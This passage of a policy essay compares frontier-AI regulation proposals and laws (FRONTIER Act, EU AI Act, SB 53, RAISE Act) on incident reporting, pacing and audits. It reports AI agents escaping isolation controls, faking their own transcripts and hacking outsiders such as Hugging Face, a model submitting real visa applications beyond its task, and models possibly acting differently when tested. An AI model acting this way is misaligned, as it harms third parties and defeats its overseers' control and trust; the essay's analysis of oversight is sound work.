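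Under the bill's unusual standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If a verifier applied this literally, a model expected to bring $1 trillion of benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, because the expected loss would be $500 billion. Someone who thinks nobody may impose such a gamble on the public would reject the standard itself, however carefully a verifier applied it.

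A verifier also has commercial reasons to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so a verifier that lost one client might lose half its income. To discourage leniency, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. They lose their licence if models they approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had warned the developer and it failed to act.

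Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers, paid from a common fund. This deals with the conflict more directly, since Larch could not dismiss an evaluator for being strict. Khan asks why the work should be private at all. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to inspect, but officials could inspect five.

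The bill would also protect a verifier from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury that the verifier caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk approving a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But protection this broad would leave the possible loss of a licence as almost the only incentive for verifiers to be careful.

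Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks its oversight would begin too late without records made as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December can learn why Larch left its monitoring off in July only if someone recorded the reason at the time.

### An industry body

Demis Hassabis has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and hears appeals.

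For AI, the main attraction would be that a company could not escape penalties by resigning. The body could pay its staff more than a government agency can, and probably change its rules faster. If its rules covered tests inside the company, it could discipline Larch for the break-out before Heron reached the public.

The main difficulty is that an industry body for frontier AI would have few members. A body with five or ten developers would depend on each of them for money and expertise, and they could write rules that suited their own models and kept out newcomers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dominate it. Government approval of the rules would be a real check if the approving agency understood them, but the agency would then need some of its own experts, and the industry body was meant to reduce that need. Board seats for outsiders and fees that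 no member could withhold would help more.

### Limits on pace

The designs described so far depend on whether a developer or a model is safe enough. Pacing can delay even a model that passes its tests. The AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation before seeking an international agreement.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles:

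1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
5. The law limits how fast the frontier as a whole advances.

He would let the government block risky training, and would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

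The waiting period is more precise than most proposals for slowing down. If every new model were much stronger than the last, a developer could complete at most four to six rounds a year, and fewer after allowing for training time. People would have two or three months to examine each model before it influenced its successor. Larch immediately used Heron to write the code for Heron's successor, which this rule would have forbidden.

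A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten improvements of 10% multiply a model's score by about 2.6, though no single step looks large. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. Someone would then have to choose which score to use. OpenAI's leaders suggested a measure at the end of November. Any such measure gives developers a reason to improve their models in ways it doesn't capture.

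Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the "race to the top" behind the proposal, arguing that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its staying in front leads rivals to speed up. This objection applies more to Anthropic's conduct than to a law, since a waiting period would bind Anthropic too.

### Heron from training to release

The table shows which outsider, if any, could order Larch to stop at each stage, assuming that each law is in force and that the approval rule covers only release.

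| Design | Before training | After the break-out | During internal use | At or after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The agency, by refusing clearance |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Anthropic's June framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | An agency or court, after a violation |
| Licence | The licensing agency | The licensing agency | The licensing agency | The licensing agency |
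| Supervision with bank-style powers | The supervisor | The supervisor | The supervisor | The supervisor |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, in practice | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Industry body | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | The body, if its rules cover release |
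| Amodei's November proposal | The government, if the training is risky | The government, if further training is risky | The waiting period forbids work on a successor | Depends on how Congress writes the law |

Before training, a licensing agency would want evidence of good security, and a supervisor would expect to see the plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would need only to have registered, published its framework and hired its auditor and verifier. Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's blueprint also require companies to write down how they manage risk, but not to ask permission to train.

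**After the break-out.** Small differences in wording determine whether Larch would have to tell the government that Heron had entered another company's server. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which Larch would have to report within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries would still qualify if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of such harm. OpenAI's blueprint refers to incidents "involving deployed models", and Larch had not yet deployed Heron.

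On a literal reading, OpenAI's wording would also exclude much of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack if the model was large enough, although the bill requires developers to inform the government and doesn't require them to inform the victim. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models after the attack.

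**During internal use.** The FRONTIER Act would normally require Larch to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, so Heron's two months of work might be over before the department read about it. Anthropic's proposal would require a risk report every six months, which would cover Heron if it was substantially riskier than Larch's public models, but the agency's remedies would apply only to deployment. Supervisors or embedded evaluators would know about Heron's work at once.

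At release, an approval agency would examine Heron's hacking ability and could refuse clearance. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would reach the same finding about that ability, but Larch could publish a reply and release Heron anyway.

The FRONTIER Act requires a public report by the time of release, but it does not require clearance. If the verifier considered Larch's safeguards too weak, Larch would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Larch would send both views to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original finding. Larch could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding records or missing a report, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing the verifier's advice. The department might fill this gap, since the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

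A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend Heron's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office says a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. Larch could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying the order would cost Larch up to $10 million a day, nearly twice what it earns.

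No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds that a catastrophe was imminent. An administration repeating the export-control letter of June 2026 would have to give a different reason. But the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A determined Secretary could argue that any dangerous model poses a present risk, even if nobody expects a disaster soon, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant that.

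If Larch had trained Heron with 5 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic's framework would still cover it, but the FRONTIER Act would not, however good the model was at hacking. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to do more with less computation, more capable models will fall below the threshold.

### Stalled in Congress

None of these proposals is federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor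 by mid-September.

OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits.

Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

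On 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord at the White House, Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, the Republican John Kennedy had tried the same shortcut for an "AI Emergency Button Act" and also met an objection (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Because one objection was enough, neither defeat shows how the bill would have fared in an ordinary vote.

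Whether federal law should override state law is one of the harder disagreements to settle. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic, agrees on both points.

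Developers reasonably object to following different audit rules in different states. But Khan, discussing OpenAI's blueprint, warned that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal replacement was ready. The FRONTIER Act's timetable gives this worry some support. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

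The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

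## The laws in force and what they have achieved

While these bills are pending in Congress, frontier developers already have binding duties in the European Union and California. Duties in New York and Illinois will begin in January 2027. None of the four laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. They mostly require developers to document how they manage severe risks, publish some of that documentation, and report serious incidents to officials.

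| Law | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Not required by the Act itself |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
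| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Each company must keep technical documentation, give information about its model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

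The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year after they began, and providers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

The maximum fine for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. The Commission can also order a model off the market. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to watch ten developers, if the staff have the right skills and the developers cooperate.

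Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

### Three similar state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.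 The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the department that regulates banks and insurers,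 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in July 2026 and added a requirement for an annual independent audit. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new Californian law creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits, while another has the state convene working groups to set standards for them. California does not yet require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

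### What has changed since SB 53 took effect

Two long assessments published in the autumn of 2026 broadly approve of the approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments and the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

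The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. The law requires developers to produce evidence that later rules can use. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions and then checks what they claim. Singer and colleagues consider this a critical first step, but think California still has to build up its capacity for evaluations, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

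Oversight has so far relied much more on trust than on verification, and no state audit is due before 2028. Expertise is also scarce enough that people often move between organisations. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Californian agency that receives incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

California's SB 53 has made some of developers' earlier promises enforceable. When British parliamentarians accused Google in 2025 of publishing safety details for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, nobody had the authority to settle the matter. California now requires developers to publish a report by the day they release a model. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted.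 But the law still allows a developer to weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, when it narrowed its promise to delay dangerous research.

The law also gives developers a reason to keep their binding promises modest. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its better-known safety policy voluntary. That same February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A clearer promise would have been easier to enforce against OpenAI.

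It is hard to tell whether any of this has made models safer. The leading developers were publishing frameworks before the law existed and would probably have continued without it. Incident reports are a better test of the law's effect, because companies have an obvious reason to keep embarrassing ones quiet.

### Who had to report the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, few of the existing rules clearly applied.

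| Law | Did OpenAI have to report the attack? |
| --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet in force, and they use essentially the same definition as California |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office |
| US federal law | No clear duty |

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and a companion piece on SB 53 examine the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that California recognises. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it reaches the 50-person or $1 billion level. The attack on Hugging Face caused no death or bodily injury and did not reach either level.

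The fourth kind comes closer to covering the attack. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents had escaped the controls meant to isolate them, and some had faked their own transcripts. Amodei thought the attack showed that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, which is an argument for reporting it under this heading. But developers can easily interpret the quoted phrase in their own favour, and in this case the state did not disagree. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that officials told Mission Local the attack fell below the threshold.

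Even a wider definition might not have covered it. SB 53 applies to incidents involving a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI used that many to train the main model.

In Europe, the first problem is the definition of "serious incident". The Act limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. Only the property category could plausibly cover the attack, and LawAI notes that property here seems to mean physical objects.

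The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the code of practice gives signatories five days to report one. LawAI argues that breaches in which the model is the attacker also count, since the Commission's examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment. That seems the better reading, given what incident reports are for, but courts are not bound by the guidelines or the code.

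The other difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so the Act probably covered the whole incident. If only unreleased models had taken part, it would have been much more doubtful that the duty applied, even though a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable.

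Other incidents suggest that much depends on the company's goodwill. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more cases. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

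Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident. California's reporting rule may therefore have required no reports of breakouts in a year that had several serious ones.

### Widening the definition

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed. In the order, he also asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would include attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

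LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, including a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, the theft of unreleased weights, and a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so it would cover dangerous models that are now exempt because they were trained with less computation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also recommends reporting near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

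The federal government already has a definition of this sort, but only in voluntary guidance, which three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published in October. The guidance defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions nobody instructed and compromising its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies this definition to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. No hacker was involved, and existing cybersecurity rules would hardly have described what happened.

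A wide definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports. An agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone has arguably got around a control, and developers run millions of agents. A sensible rule would require quick reports of attacks on outsiders and periodic summaries of other incidents, though agency staff would still have to read the summaries and notice patterns.

Developers may also look less hard for incidents if finding one creates a duty to report it. LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting them. Both LawAI and GovAI suggest some protection from penalties for companies that report early and candidly, similar to what aviation regulators offer pilots. Hoefer points out that a good report shows a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when. The protection would still have to be narrow, because also blocking lawsuits by victims would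 weaken the deterrent that liability is supposed to provide.

A report is also of limited use without a way to investigate. In California, a report need only include when the incident happened, why it is reportable, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain" account of events. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) objects that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Outside investigators learned as much as they did about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and chose to share them.

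### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The incidents led to official investigations, though several relied on older laws. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission didn't need an AI law to do this. But a charge of deceptive business practices usually depends on what a company told its customers, so it might pose little risk to a developer that had a dangerous accident but had promised little.

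Criminal law fits these cases badly. The main American hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks prosecutors still have an arguable case and should test it. It also thinks Congress should extend the statute to companies that recklessly cause such access through their agents.

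In Europe, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models could open that month or slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

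*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The cases could therefore decide how much of a developer's internal work Europe can regulate. If the companies win on this point, the strongest of the four laws would cover little of what developers do before release.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but private plaintiffs under that law must show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe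 has not yet caused any such loss.

### Washington against the state laws

President Trump opposes most state regulation of AI. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked for a draft federal law to replace them.

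A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one (pre-emption) and a court can strike one down. The Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The order does not seem to have deterred the states much, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

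The argument for a single national rule is stronger than that vote suggests. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that a few large Democratic states are imposing costly rules on the whole country. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, explains why frontier AI might be a special case. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but a developer can't afford a separate training run for each state, so a change that one state demands in training reaches users everywhere.

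This is a good objection to a state law that regulates how developers train their models. It is a much weaker objection to SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, because a company can send the same safety framework to California, New York and Illinois without changing the model.

### Review before release, without a statute

Trump's administration has gone further than any state in controlling releases. Its June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licence. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the review is in effect a licence, created by several steps together rather than by any single one.

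Two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

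The delay lasted only 13 days, and OpenAI agreed to it. A company might well accept a short delay to stay on good terms with its government, or because it shared the concern. But Conner's argument does not depend on OpenAI having objected, because a developer that had just watched the government take a rival's products off the market would probably agree to much of what the government asked.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal group critical of this president, but Conner would keep the government's power to restrict a dangerous model because he accepts that it may be needed. He asks Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Someone who thinks the government should never hold back a model would object to his remedy as much as to the present arrangement.

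### Complaints of too little and too much

People who want stricter laws complain that developers largely decide what counts as reasonable. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose the level of risk at which it will act. A company that promises only to "consider" pausing can comply by considering it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law more favorably, as creating a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. SB 1047 would have created such a duty, whereas under SB 53 a court can ask whether a developer did what it promised but has little basis for deciding whether its precautions were good enough.

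The journalist Jason Winshell attributes some of the weakness to industry lobbying, reporting that California traded away safety and liability provisions under pressure (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects. The law's main protection now covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an ordinary engineer who noticed AI agents leaving each other messages. Other Californian laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

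Critics object that several states require nearly the same documents and get little safety in return. The cost is easy to exaggerate. If compliance took ten people at $300,000 a year each, the smallest company with the full set of duties would spend 0.6% of its revenue, and OpenAI or Google would spend a far smaller share. The objection about safety is harder to answer after a year in which California's reporting rule missed the incidents that alarmed people most.

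The three state laws are similar, which limits the burden on developers, but New York and Illinois also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. If California alone widens that definition, developers will have to apply different tests to the same incident within days of discovering it.

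## What tests and audits can show

Illinois will make large frontier developers hire outside auditors from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on what licensed verifiers find. Both rely on outsiders being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Koonin doubts that any fixed test can distinguish them for long. If he is right, a strict law could cost a lot and still let dangerous models through.

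### What a pass proves

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Ten of the 865 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, 25 would pass, and a pass would lower the chance to about 2.8%, a reduction of less than half.

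A flag is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because only 40 of the 135 flagged models are dangerous. An agency that banned every flagged model would block more than two safe models for each dangerous one, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to examine the model more closely.

How reassuring a pass is also depends on what people believed before the test. Someone who thinks 30% of new models are dangerous should still put the chance that a model is dangerous at almost 9% after it passes. Two people can therefore trust the same test, see the same result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

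A second test with the same error rates would lower the chance to about 0.3% if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests missed the same ten dangerous models, passing both would be no better evidence of safety than passing one. This could happen if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The 80% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous to try the tests on. Researchers can build a few such models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a flaw that researchers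 plant on purpose may be easier to find than one nobody intended. Still, the result suggests that what auditors can find depends heavily on their access to the model.

### What outsiders get to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators, like the fourth team, could only send a model questions and read its answers. Developers usually set the terms in confidential contracts, and they could influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what the evaluator published. Most assessments also covered a system at only one point in time, although companies often update their systems afterwards.

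Evaluators may also have very little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 got six months. A short test is particularly weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a model breaks into a server during the test, it clearly has the skill, but if it fails, a criminal with better tools and more patience might still get it to succeed.

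Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents achieves no more than one with none. He argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. By that standard there are far too few auditors, and developers are competing to hire the same people.

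Even an evaluator with unusually good access may be unable to share the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

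Openly redacting evidence is much better than silently editing it, and Anthropic had a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence could have made the AI race worse. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check that judgement without revealing the evidence to competitors.

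Some dangers arise when nobody is testing for them. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a model OpenAI never meant to release. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, security and the way a company makes safety decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that outsiders could track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

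Other harms appear only long after release. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) give the example of a teenager who slowly becomes dependent on an AI companion, which no test of single answers would reveal. They add that developers mostly test with a typical adult user in mind.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to set out what a proper audit would involve. It defines one as rigorous checking, by a third party, of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. Because audits can be more or less thorough, the paper proposes four levels:

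| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice |
| 2 | How the company as a whole handles risk, with more access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The same, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
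| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The labels would help readers most when a developer announces that it has "passed an audit", which at present could mean almost anything. If nobody can yet reach the fourth level, no audit today can rule out that a developer is hiding something serious.

Brundage and colleagues recommend eight remedies, two for each of four problems:

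- **Quality:** pay for independent checks on audits, and create an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
- **Too few auditors:** set up an accreditation programme, and protect good-faith testing from legal action.
- **Weak incentives:** settle whether ordinary insurance covers AI risks, and make audits a condition of government contracts.
- **Missing methods:** fund research on the two highest levels, and try them out at the leading companies.

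Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or insure against their failures, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. They still acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards. Without such standards, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework. Deciding whether the framework is good enough is harder, and none of the eight remedies sets an acceptable level of risk.

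### Auditors who depend on their clients

Financial auditing is the obvious precedent for paying one private company to check another's claims, and Brundage and colleagues find both encouragement and warnings in it. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors approved accounts that turned out to be false, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

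Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered much more to the Houston partners who handled it. An AI auditor with only five possible clients would depend on each one far more than Andersen depended on Enron.

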